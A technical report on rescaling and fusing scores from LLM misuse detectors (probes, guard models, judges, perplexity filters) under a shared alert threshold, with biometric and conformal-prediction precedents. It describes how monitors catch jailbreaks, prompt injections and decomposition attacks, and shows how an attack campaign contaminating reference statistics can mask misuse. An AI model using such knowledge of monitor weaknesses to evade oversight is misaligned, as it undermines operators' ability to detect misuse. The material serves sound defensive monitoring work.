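# Score normalisation and calibration for combining different misuse detectors under one alert threshold

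## Why raw scores from different detectors cannot share one threshold

Score normalisation converts scores from different instruments to a common scale so that they can be compared, added or checked against one threshold. Biometrics has long relied on it. A system that checks both a fingerprint and a face gets two similarity scores in unrelated units, and *Multimodal Biometric Systems* (2010) presents normalisation as the remedy for "incomparable classifier output scores".

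Services that offer a language model to the public monitor messages for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They often run several detectors on each message, because one may catch an attack that another misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a detector that reads the model's internal state and needs little compute picked up partly different signals from a separate classifier that reads the text, and that the pair could outperform either one alone. But each detector produces a different kind of score, and the service has to make a single decision about whether to raise an alert.

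### What the detectors put out

A *score* is the number a detector gives a message, and a higher score means the message is more suspicious. Four kinds of detector recur in the literature, and their scores have little else in common.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numerical state of the monitored model as it processes a message. In the linear version, the probe takes the activation vector $\psi_t$ at each token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), weights it with learned numbers $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

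$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

The result is a logit, which can be any real number. Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1. Each token has its own logit, so the designers also have to choose how to reduce a whole message to one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tries the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token, two weighted averages and the maximum of a rolling mean. This choice changes the scale of the scores. For example, extra tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, so under that method long messages tend to score higher than short ones whatever their content.

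A guard model is a language model trained to read a conversation against a written policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is usually the probability it gives to the token "unsafe", so it runs from 0 to 1. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a rating, such as an integer from 1 to 10. Some judges return only yes or no. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points out that such a judge has one fixed operating point for each version of its prompt, whereas a probe's sensitivity can be adjusted continuously.

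The perplexity filter is the odd one out, since it contains no notion of harm at all. It measures how improbable a language model finds the text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ tokens. The value is 1 for perfectly predictable text and has no upper limit. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses a windowed version as a baseline against detectors that use activations and gradients. Such a filter can catch attacks that append strange strings of characters, but a harmful request in fluent English produces little signal.

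### From a score to an alert

A message raises an alert when its score is at or above the *threshold*. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign messages that raise an alert, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR), which some papers call recall, is the share of misuse messages that do. The *base rate* is the share of all messages that are misuse. It affects the mix of true and false alerts in the reviewers' queue, but not the FPR or TPR.

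An FPR is always relative to a particular population of benign messages. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of the Anthropic system above, had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from the harder GPQA. Measuring how a detector behaves on harmless messages therefore requires a *benign reference set*, a collection of such messages with their scores, and the result depends on where the messages came from.

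From that set comes the most useful single number for comparing detectors. The *benign p-value* of a message is the share of benign messages that score at least as high:

$$p(s) = \frac{\text{number of benign messages with score} \geq s}{\text{number of benign messages}}$$

A message's benign p-value is the false positive rate the service would have if it set the threshold exactly at that message's score. A small p-value means the score is unusual for a benign message, but it is not the probability that the message is misuse.

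Papers usually summarise a detector with a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse message scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or cubing every score changes the thresholds but not the AUROC. Two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.95 may therefore need cut-offs of −1 and 9. Tehabsim and colleagues also warn that a detector with a high AUROC can still catch only a small fraction of some attack family at the low FPRs that a deployed service requires.

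### An invented example: message X

In this example with invented figures, a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are misuse and 999,900 are benign. It runs a probe P, a guard model G and a judge J, each of which scores an incoming message, X.

| Detector | Possible scores | Benign mean | Benign standard deviation | Score of X | Benign p-value of X | Benign messages a day scoring as high |
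|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe P | any number | −4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.135% | about 1,350 |
| Guard model G | 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 1.2% | about 12,000 |
| Judge J | 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.4% | about 4,000 |

If the service applied a raw cut-off of 0.5 to all three detectors, the probe would raise about 1,350 false alerts a day, the guard model would raise at least 12,000, and the judge would flag every message, since its lowest possible rating is 1. Changing the cut-off does not help, because the judge flags every message at any cut-off up to 1, and the guard model cannot flag anything at a cut-off above 1. Averaging the raw scores fails for a similar reason. The three scores of X add up to 8.12, and the judge contributes 7 of that simply because its scale uses larger numbers.

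Putting all scores on the same range does not make them comparable. In the example, the sigmoid converts the probe's logit of 0.5 to 0.62, which matches the guard model's score to two decimals, so the two detectors appear to agree. But benign messages reach 0.62 about nine times as often on the guard model as on the probe, so a score of 0.62 from the probe is much stronger evidence that a message is unusual.

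Real classifiers can differ by far more than that. *When Benchmarks Lie* includes two prompt-injection detectors, which look for instructions that an attacker has planted in material a model reads, such as an email. Both have the same base model and were fine-tuned on prompt-injection data, but on the same test corpus one flagged 4.2% of benign messages and the other flagged 82.4%.

### A benchmark that had to put scores in one format

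In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor configurations, a mix of prompted language models and guard models, on about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with a user and various tools. Some transcripts contain prompt injections. Others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one by one. The researchers wanted to analyse all the monitors with the same code, but the outputs came in different formats. Some monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 10, others gave a probability, one gave a number from 0 to 100, and the guard models gave a verdict.

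They chose the 1-to-10 scale and converted everything else to a probability $p$ first, then to a suspicion score:

$$\text{suspicion} = 1 + 9p$$

For the 0-to-100 monitor, $p$ is the score divided by 100. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, it comes from the probabilities at the position where the verdict appears:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team, has a third verdict, "controversial", alongside "safe" and "unsafe". The score used here adds half the probability of "controversial" to the probability of "unsafe", then divides by the total for all three verdicts. The half weight is a convention, since nothing in the model's output establishes that a controversial message is half as suspicious as an unsafe one.

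After the probe's logit is put through the sigmoid, the same formula gives message X scores of 6.6 on the probe (P), 6.6 on the guard model (G) and 7 on the judge (J). These scores are close, but by benign p-value the probe's is the rarest of the three and the guard model's is by far the most ordinary.

Pramod and colleagues put all their monitors' scores in a common format, but they don't assume that the same score means the same thing from each monitor. They choose each monitor's threshold from its own scores on benign transcripts, and they never combine monitors. Their results support this caution. For one monitor, which reads the conversation so far and rates the agent's latest action, the cut-off that gives a 10% FPR is 1.2 on the prompt-injection transcripts and 8.2 on the decomposition transcripts. The cut-off moves across most of the range even though the prompt, the scale and the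 FPR budget stay the same.

On a coarse scale, the false-positive budget may also fall between two available cut-offs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor model, a cut-off of 9 flagged about 14% of benign decomposition transcripts, which exceeded the 10% budget. The only remaining cut-off was 10, which caught 55% of the harmful transcripts. Qwen3.5 2B, a much smaller model, caught 88% within the budget with the same whole-conversation prompt. Its scores are averages of five ratings, so they move in steps of 0.2 and allow finer cut-offs. The two models ranked transcripts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.945 for Haiku and 0.941 for Qwen, but only Qwen had a usable cut-off near the budget. The Haiku run covered only a quarter of the transcripts, so the exact gap is uncertain.

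Even a score of 1 was ambiguous in this set-up, because the software also recorded a 1 when it could not read a rating in the reply. When Qwen3.6 27B ran with its reasoning mode on, the reasoning used up the output allowance before any rating appeared, and one monitor's AUROC dropped from 0.967 to 0.500. All these monitors read only text, and one model wrote the transcripts, so the benchmark does not show how a probe's logits would have fitted under a shared threshold, though there is no obvious reason they would have been easier to accommodate.

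### Four operations, and the trouble with "calibration"

Turning several raw scores into one alert can involve four operations. *Normalisation* re-expresses a score relative to a reference group, such as the benign reference set, and needs no examples of misuse. In biometrics the word often has a narrower sense, which *Multibiometric* (2012) defines as changing the location and scale of each matcher's score distribution so that all the scores share a common domain. *Probability calibration* maps a score to the observed frequency of misuse at that score, so that about 30% of messages with a calibrated score of 0.3 are misuse. It requires labelled messages, including examples of misuse. *Fusion* combines the scores of several detectors into one. *Threshold setting* chooses the cut-off.

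Much of the detection literature uses "calibration" for threshold setting. Cunningham and colleagues "calibrated" their classifier thresholds to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *TERM* (2026), on a jailbreak defence, has thresholds "calibrated" on benign data to an FPR of at most 5%. For Tehabsim and colleagues, calibration data are the benign prompts $C$ that fix the threshold for a target FPR $\alpha$:

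$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

One way to choose a detector's threshold $\tau_\alpha$ is to set it so that a share $\alpha$ of the benign scores lies above it. This is sensible, but it doesn't change the scores, so a detector can have a carefully chosen threshold even when its scores are worthless as probabilities.

The guard model's 0.62 in the example is the probability that a language model gives to a word, which is easily mistaken for the probability that the message is misuse. About 12,000 benign messages a day score 0.62 or higher on G, and the service receives only 100 misuse messages in total. Even if all 100 scored that high, fewer than 1% of the messages scoring 0.62 or higher would be misuse.

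### Where to put the threshold

The simplest design gives each detector its own threshold and raises an alert when any of them is crossed, so the scores don't need to be comparable. In biometrics, combining verdicts this way is called *decision-level fusion*, and *A Survey of Multibiometric Systems* (2012) lists AND, OR and majority voting among the rules for doing it. If the service allows each of its three detectors an FPR of 0.1%, it gets between 1,000 false alerts a day (when all three flag the same benign messages) and 3,000 (when no two flag the same one). Message X gets through because its benign p-values of 0.135%, 1.2% and 0.4% are all above 0.1%, and near misses on several detectors don't add up to an alert.

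A cascade also avoids comparing scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model decides the roughly 8% of cases in between. This saves a lot of computation, but each stage still needs cut-offs on its own scale.

A second design rescales each score first and then applies one threshold to all of them. For example, it might convert the scores to benign p-values and alert whenever any detector's p-value is 0.1% or lower. This produces exactly the same alerts as separate thresholds at 0.1% each, so X still triggers no alert. However, the design is easier to maintain because there is one setting instead of three, and a new detector doesn't need its own cut-off. Reviewers can also sort all messages by their smallest p-value from any detector.

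Near misses on several detectors can add up only if the threshold applies to a *fused* score. How much they should add up to depends on how often the same benign messages score high on several detectors. If the three detectors in the example were independent on benign traffic, the share of benign messages scoring at least as high as X on all three would be 0.00135 × 0.012 × 0.004, or about one in 15 million. If the same benign messages scored high on all three, the share could be as high as 0.135%. Detectors that read the same message are unlikely to be independent, so the true share lies between these figures, and a fusion rule that ignores the overlap will overstate the combined evidence. The second stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which would be 500 alerts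 a day at the hypothetical service's volume.

The main reason to use a shared threshold is that reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages a day. *General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples* (2020) describes the same arrangement in network security, where operators combine different anomaly detectors linearly and pass only a small fraction of traffic to a human analyst. With separate thresholds, someone has to divide the reviewers' time among the detectors in advance, and a noisy detector uses up its share even if its alerts are poor. A shared threshold gives the service one alert budget, one queue ordered by suspicion and one setting to maintain.

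A fused score also lets a fault in one detector affect the others' alerts. When an update to the guard model raises its scores on benign messages, only the guard model's own alerts are affected if each detector has a separate threshold. With a fused score, the shift affects the ranking of every message, and the extra false alerts displace cases that the probe and the judge had ranked correctly.

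## Z-normalisation and related rescaling

Z-normalisation turns a score into the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average benign score. If a detector's scores on the benign reference set have mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$, a message with raw score $s$ gets the z-score

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

The units cancel, so a logit, a probability and a rating from 1 to 10 all become plain numbers of standard deviations. The method needs only two statistics per detector. Nandakumar (2005), in *Integration of Multiple Cues in Biometric Systems*, describes it as the most commonly used normalisation. For message X it gives

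$$z_P = \frac{0.5-(-4)}{1.5} = 3.0 \qquad z_G = \frac{0.62-0.04}{0.12} \approx 4.83 \qquad z_J = \frac{7-1.8}{1.2} \approx 4.33$$

The guard model's score now looks the most unusual of the three, and the probe's the least. The benign p-values give the opposite order: 0.135% for the probe, 0.4% for the judge and 1.2% for the guard model.

A shared cut-off $c$ on the z-scores is equivalent to a separate raw cut-off of $\mu_B + c\,\sigma_B$ for each detector. The shared cut-off treats the detectors equally only if benign scores more than $c$ standard deviations above the mean are equally rare on all of them.

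### Z-norm in speaker verification

A speaker verification system checks a caller's identity by scoring a recording of the call against a stored model of the claimed person's voice, and accepts the claim if the score is high enough. Some voice models give higher scores than others to everyone, impostors included, so a single threshold is too lax for some people and too strict for others.

Speaker-recognition researchers correct for this with Z-norm. They score recordings of other people against the claimed speaker's model and put the mean and standard deviation of these impostor scores into the formula above. In a misuse monitor, the detector replaces the speaker model, and benign messages replace the impostor recordings because both should get low scores.

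The idea goes back at least to Li and Porter's 1988 paper, *Normalizations and selection of speech segments for speaker recognition scoring*, which dealt with very short, uncontrolled speech samples. The paper describes two normalisations. One uses the means and variances of an unknown sample's scores against many speakers' models, which is closer to what researchers now call T-normalisation. The other uses the range of scores that the supposed speaker's model gets against other speakers' models, and makes acceptance thresholds easier to set when the impostor could be anybody.

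Speaker-verification research in the 1990s, including Douglas Reynolds's, also used a different correction called likelihood normalisation, which compares the claimed speaker's likelihood with that of other speakers. Markov and Nakagawa (1998) point out that this is meaningless when the task is to pick one speaker out of many and the correction is applied only once per utterance. Dividing every candidate's likelihood by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Z-normalisation likewise never changes the order in which a single detector ranks messages, so it matters only when scores from different detectors are combined.

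Mirghafori and Heck (2002) used a method similar to Z-norm to calculate a threshold for each speaker. Their system continually adapted its voice models to new recordings, which raised scores for both true speakers and impostors, so a fixed threshold accepted more impostors. Updating a guard model can raise benign scores in the same way. Re-estimating $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ after the update corrects for a shift or stretch of the benign scores, but not for a change in the shape of their distribution.

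### When benign scores have a heavy tail

A z-score shows how rare a score is only if the shape of the benign distribution is known. In a normal distribution, 0.135% of values lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. This matches the probe's benign p-value for X because the invented probe's benign scores are normally distributed. If the guard model's benign scores were also normal, about 7 in 10 million benign messages would score 4.83 or more standard deviations above the mean, which is less than one a day at this service, but the actual number is about 12,000 a day.

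The guard model's scores cannot be normally distributed, because the lowest possible score, 0, is only a third of a standard deviation below the mean. Nearly all of the spread therefore comes from benign messages that score well above the mean. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The judge's scores also have a heavy tail. If they were normally distributed, about 7 benign messages a day would score at or above X's rating, but about 4,000 do.

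The exponential distribution gives a cleaner measure of the damage. Its mean and standard deviation are equal, so a cut-off at $z = 3.09$ lies 4.09 means above zero, and the share of scores beyond it is

$$e^{-(1+3.09)} \approx 0.0167$$

For normal scores, the same cut-off gives an FPR of 0.1%, or 1,000 false alerts per million benign messages, compared with about 16,700 for exponential scores. The exponential detector would need a cut-off of 5.91 to produce only 1,000. Real scores can have an exponential shape. Nandakumar found that his fingerprint matcher's impostor scores closely followed the pattern that search-engine researchers model as exponential.

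If the shape of the score distribution is unknown, the mean and standard deviation guarantee very little. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of scores at or above $\mu_B + c\,\sigma_B$ to $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 9.5% at $c = 3.09$. To guarantee an FPR of 0.1% for any shape, the cut-off would have to be 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, which the guard model could never reach because its z-scores cannot go above 8.

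With a shared cut-off of $z = 3.09$, the example service would therefore get about 1,000 false alerts a day from the probe, at least 4,000 from the judge and at least 12,000 from the guard model. Message X would trigger the guard model and the judge but not the probe, even though its score is rarest on the probe.

A z-score also depends on the scale on which the detector's scores are recorded. Suppose the probe's designers had applied the sigmoid before recording scores. Its benign scores would then have a mean of about 0.044 and a standard deviation of about 0.073, and X's score of 0.62 would have a z-score of 7.9 instead of 3.0. The probe would still rank messages in the same order, and X's benign p-value would still be 0.135%, but the probe's z-score for X would go from the lowest of the three to the highest. Choosing the scale on which benign scores are closest to normally distributed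 reduces this problem, and converting scores to percentiles removes the dependence on scale.

*Robust Fusion*, a paper on combining recognition algorithms, describes choosing a normalisation as fundamentally difficult because score distributions differ so much between sources. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. An alert threshold lies among those values, whereas the mean and standard deviation describe the whole distribution.

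### Min-max, median and tanh scaling

Other rescalings replace the mean and standard deviation with different estimates of where the scores lie and how widely they spread. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling assumes that the bounds are known, as they are for a probability or a rating from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues rescaled a monitor's 0-to-100 scores this way in their benchmark. A probe's logits have no bounds, so the designers have to take the minimum and maximum from the reference set, where a single message can change the scale for all the others. Suppose the probe's scores on 10,000 benign messages run from −10 to 2, which gives message X a scaled score of 0.875. If one odd benign message with a logit of 14 joins the set, X's scaled score falls to 0.44, and every other message's scaled score also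 halves. The same outlier lowers X's z-score only from 3.00 to 2.98.

An alternative is to use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

$$s' = \frac{s - \text{median}}{\text{MAD}} \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}\left(|s_i - \text{median}|\right)$$

A single outlier, however extreme, has almost no effect on the median or the median absolute deviation (MAD). For normally distributed scores, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so the result can be read as a z-score. With this factor, a cut-off of 3.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.02% on such scores; without it, the rate is 0.9%. Rubix ML's *Robust Z-Score* anomaly detector, which has a default cut-off of 3.5, uses the median and MAD because its training data may already contain outliers. It takes the absolute value of the deviations, so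 it also flags unusually low scores, whereas a misuse monitor should flag only high ones.

The median and MAD describe the middle half of the scores and don't measure the tail, so they are poorly suited to detectors that give most benign messages nearly the same score. If the guard model's benign scores had a median of 0.01 and a MAD of 0.005, X would get a rescaled score of 122, compared with about 4.4 on the probe. If the judge gave more than half of all benign messages a 1, its MAD would be zero and the rescaled score would be undefined. On exponential scores, a cut-off of 3.09 with the 1.4826 factor gives an FPR of 5.5%, more than three times the ordinary z-score's rate.

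Tanh scaling is an attempt to keep the resistance to outliers without this loss. In Nandakumar's version,

$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh\left(0.01\,\frac{s-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right)+1\right\}$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are Hampel estimates of the mean and standard deviation. These estimates give scores near the centre full influence. Further out, a score's influence stops growing with its distance, then shrinks, and finally drops to zero. Nandakumar set the three boundaries so that they enclosed 70%, 85% and 95% of the scores. Where to put them is a judgement about how much of the tail is noise.

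The hyperbolic tangent has little effect here, because $\tanh(u)$ is almost equal to $u$ for small inputs. For any z-score that is likely to occur, the formula reduces to about $0.5 + 0.005z$. With the benign means and standard deviations of the example, X gets 0.515 on the probe, 0.524 on the guard model and 0.522 on the judge, which is the same misleading order as before. The protection against outliers in the reference comes from the Hampel estimates, and tanh scaling has the same heavy-tail problem as the z-score.

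### Which messages belong in the reference

The formulas work with any reference group. A service could obviously use messages known to be harmless, all of its traffic, or only its most recent traffic. Harmless messages take the most work to collect, because someone has to check them. Using all traffic needs no checking, but it includes the misuse that the detectors are supposed to find. Misuse messages with high scores raise the mean and the standard deviation, which makes those same messages look ordinary, an effect statisticians call masking.

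Suppose a detector's benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its misuse scores are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. With a purely benign reference, a cut-off at $z = 3.09$ catches 97% of misuse. If misuse makes up 5% of the reference, the mean rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 5^2} \approx 1.48$$

The same z-score then corresponds to a raw score of 4.82 instead of 3.09, and the detector catches 57%. How much is lost depends on the share of misuse, and the median and MAD (with the 1.4826 factor) hold up far better:

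| Misuse in the reference | TPR with mean and standard deviation | TPR with median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 93% | 97% |
| 5% | 57% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 91% |

At the example service's base rate of 1 in 10,000, masking would be too small to notice in statistics computed over a whole day. Statistics recomputed every hour to keep up with changes in traffic would be more vulnerable, because an automated campaign of about 2,200 messages would make up 5% of an average hour. False alerts would almost disappear during such a campaign, since fewer than one benign message in a million scores above 4.82, and reviewers could easily mistake the short queue for a quiet hour.

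Robust estimates can make detection worse when the reference data contain no attacks. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, study detectors that learn the normal behaviour of sensor-based systems. They write that most earlier work assumes attack-free training data, while some robust methods overcompensate and produce more false positives when the data are clean. The exponential example shows how this can happen, because a method that discounts the benign tail as contamination then raises alerts on it. A service that can obtain a checked benign set should therefore use it with the ordinary statistics or, if the tail is heavy, with percentiles. The median and MAD are more useful when the reference set is unchecked and the benign scores are close to normally distributed.

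Labelled examples of misuse would allow a better correction. *F-ratio Client-Dependent Normalisation on Biometric Authentication Tasks* (2005) introduces a method that also uses scores from genuine users, the counterpart of misuse messages, and centres both distributions so that one global threshold is easy to find. The method did better than Z-norm in tests on the XM2VTS biometric database.

### Two biometric studies from 2005

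The best-known comparison of these methods is *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems* (Jain, Nandakumar and Ross, 2005). The researchers combined a face matcher, a fingerprint matcher and a hand-geometry matcher on a database of 100 users. Nandakumar's thesis reports the study in more detail. The 100 users came from two sets of 50, and many were composites that paired one person's hand at random with another person's face and fingerprint. The researchers estimated each method's parameters from six genuine and six impostor comparisons per user, tested on the rest, and repeated the split 40 times.

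The table below gives Nandakumar's averages in this report's terms, counting an accepted genuine user as a true positive and an accepted impostor as a false positive. All figures are TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%. The fingerprint matcher, the best of the three, reached about 83.6% on its own.

| Rescaling | Sum of the three scores | Highest of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| None, except turning distances into similarities | 98.3% | 46.7% |
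| Min-max | 97.8% | 67.0% |
| Z-score | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Median and MAD | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Double sigmoid (an S-shaped curve centred where genuine and impostor scores overlap) | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| Tanh | 98.5% | 86.9% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that min-max, z-score and tanh scaling followed by a sum work best. But summing the unscaled scores worked about as well, which Nandakumar attributes to the raw scores already being on comparable scales. In a sum, a linear rescaling only sets each matcher's weight, which is $1/\sigma$ for the z-score. Scaling by the median and MAD did badly because the MAD of the fingerprint scores was tiny. This gave fingerprints such a large weight that the combined system was hardly better than the fingerprint matcher alone.

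Rescaling made much more difference when the system used the highest of the three scores, which is equivalent to applying one shared threshold that any matcher's score can cross. Z-score rescaling raised the TPR from 46.7% to 92.1%. Without rescaling, the hand-geometry scores dominated because they were larger numbers.

Nandakumar also added artificial outliers to the fingerprint scores. With min-max scaling, a single score at twice the original maximum cut the recognition rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, and by more at low FPRs. With the z-score, outliers that raised the standard deviation improved recognition, because fingerprints had previously carried too much weight. Tanh scaling showed no significant change. This supports the Hampel estimates, but the tanh results depend partly on hand-tuning. Nandakumar used only genuine scores for the estimates and set the constant for fingerprints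 to 0.1 instead of 0.01, which multiplied their weight by ten. A service without labelled misuse could not make those choices in the same way.

The study is also weak evidence for misuse detection because its random pairing makes the hand-geometry errors independent of the other two matchers' errors. A probe, a guard model and a judge all respond to the same message, so their errors may be correlated.

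Snelick, Uludag and colleagues (2005), in *Large Scale Evaluation of Multimodal Biometric Authentication Using State-of-the-Art Systems*, tested commercial fingerprint and face systems on nearly 1,000 people. Most earlier studies had used less accurate, non-commercial systems and at most a few hundred people, so it was unclear whether combining systems still helps when each is already very good. Snelick and colleagues found that combining the systems gave significant gains over either alone, and that their new normalisation and fusion methods improved accuracy further. According to Nandakumar, min-max scaling with a sum generally did best in the group's experiments, but they did not explain why. In his own results with a sum, the z-score did slightly better than min-max, 98.6% to 97.8%, so it remains unclear from the two groups' work which simple method is best.

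Vishi and Mavroeidis (2017) make a much stronger claim for tanh scaling in *An Evaluation of Score Level Fusion Approaches for Fingerprint and Finger-vein Biometrics*. They combined fingerprint and finger-vein scores for 100 people, computing z-scores from impostor scores only, as in Z-norm. When they summed the normalised scores, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 0.110% for z-scores, 0.083% for min-max and 0.0001% for tanh.

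The last figure is hard to believe. Five images of each of 200 fingers make only 2,000 genuine pairs, so one false rejection would already give a rate of 0.05%. The paper also gives conflicting error rates for some combinations of datasets, such as 0.032% in one place and 3.81% in another. Tanh scaling is almost linear, so it could have beaten the z-score in a sum only by weighting the two matchers differently.

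### Standardising language-model scores

*Align Before You Combine* (2026) applies z-scores to a mixture of language models and simple formulas, though its subject is home energy renovation and not misuse. The researchers wanted to rank 247 synthetic homes by how urgently they needed work, without any correct answers to learn from. A language model read each home's inspection notes and gave one score for heating and cooling and another for insulation. Two formulas scored the same qualities from technical data. The method standardises each of the four scores and takes their plain average:

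$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{s_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

It differs in its reference values. The researchers calculated each scorer's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on an artificial grid rather than a sample of homes. They chose five levels, from poor to good, for each of four technical features, and every scorer rated all $5^4 = 625$ combinations. The paper calls this step calibration, but it is normalisation in the sense used here. A scorer that gives every point on the grid the same score drops out, because its standard deviation is zero.

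The homes had no correct labels, so the researchers could check only whether the scores moved in the right direction as a home got worse. They did, except where the language model gave neighbouring levels the same score, a tie that standardising cannot break. To test accuracy, the researchers used three public datasets, with hand-written formulas for all the scorers. On a wine-quality dataset, standardising the scores before averaging them raised the rank correlation with the true ratings, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, from 0.192 to 0.556. The rank correlation rose from 0.859 to 0.890 on house prices, and the AUROC rose from 0.957 to 0.984 on breast-cancer data.

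Ordinary z-scores computed from the sample did about as well as the artificial grid, scoring 0.546 on wine, 0.908 on house prices and 0.983 on breast cancer. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from standardisation itself. The grid has the advantage that its reference values stay fixed when the data change, but its size grows exponentially with the number of features.

A misuse monitor could use a similar set of invented messages, ranging from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. An attack campaign could not hide by shifting this reference set. But a z-score of 2 would then mean two standard deviations above the mean of the invented set, which would not indicate how many real benign messages score that high.

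## Mapping scores to ranks and percentiles

The most direct way to find out how rare a score is among benign messages is to count. The service stores the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that a detector gave to $n$ benign messages. For each new message with score $s$, it counts how many stored scores are at least as high:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n+1}$$

The result estimates the benign p-value from a sample. Suppose the benign reference set has 10,000 messages, and 13 of them score at least as high as message X on the probe, 120 on the guard model and 40 on the judge. X then gets p-values of 14/10,001, 121/10,001 and 41/10,001, or about 0.14%, 1.21% and 0.41%. This reverses the order the z-scores gave. Many papers use the percentile instead, which is 100 minus the p-value in percent, so a p-value of 0.14% puts X at about the 99.86th percentile.

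The added 1 counts the new message among the benign ones. Without it, a score above every stored score would get a p-value of zero, which would imply that no benign message could score that high.

The count depends only on the order of the scores, so the method needs no mean, standard deviation or assumption about the tail. Any strictly increasing transformation of a detector's scores leaves the p-values unchanged. For example, recording the probe's scores after the sigmoid instead of before it changed X's z-score a lot, but it does not change X's p-value.

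### What exchangeability guarantees

Statisticians call this number a conformal p-value. Its guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the reference messages and a new benign message come from the same source in the same way, so that every ordering of their $n+1$ scores is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking each rank, and the chance that it lands among the top $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. For a benign message and any cut-off $t$, it follows that

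$$P(p \leq t) \leq t$$

An alert at $p \leq 0.1\%$ therefore has an FPR of at most 0.1%, whatever the distribution of benign scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) notes that this also holds for scores with ties, which only make the p-values larger than necessary. The detector must not have trained on the reference messages, because it may score familiar messages lower than new ones. Bates and colleagues split their clean data in two, train on one part and compute p-values from the other.

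The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the service might have collected, but the service has only one. With 999 reference messages and a cut-off of 0.1%, about one reference set in seven gives a true FPR above 0.2%, or more than 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. With 9,999 messages, only about one set in 200 does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the cause: if the reference scores happen to be low, the p-values of all later messages tend to be too small. The error therefore does not average out over a day's traffic.

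Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 95%. A simpler version applies to a single cut-off. With 9,999 reference messages, the ordinary rule for an FPR of 0.1% raises an alert when a score exceeds the tenth-highest reference score. To be at least 95% sure that the true FPR is no more than 0.1%, the service has to use the fifth-highest score instead. This halves the average FPR to 0.05%, but the service misses any misuse that scores between the two cut-offs. With fewer than 2,995 reference messages, even the highest reference score is too low a cut-off to give that 95% confidence.

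Related reference messages also weaken the guarantee, though less obviously. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) studies this problem in systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as the same product or landmark. Operators usually set a threshold by scoring every pair of different items in a reference collection and taking a high quantile. A thousand images give 499,500 pairs, but each image appears in 999 of them, so one image that resembles many others raises many scores at once. In Khazem's tests, thresholds set this way produced up to 2.87 times the intended rate of false matches.

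Khazem's alternative, COVE, adds the two images under test to the $m$ reference images and ranks their score among all the resulting pairs:

$$N = \frac{(m+2)(m+1)}{2}$$

The method declares a match if the rank divided by $N$ is at most the chosen level $\alpha$. If the items are exchangeable, the average false-match rate cannot exceed $\alpha$ for any score distribution. The smallest usable level is $1/N$, so a rate of one in a million needs about 1,400 reference items. Over 903 comparisons on real images, the median measured rate was 1.001 times the exact level, and no comparison deviated significantly.

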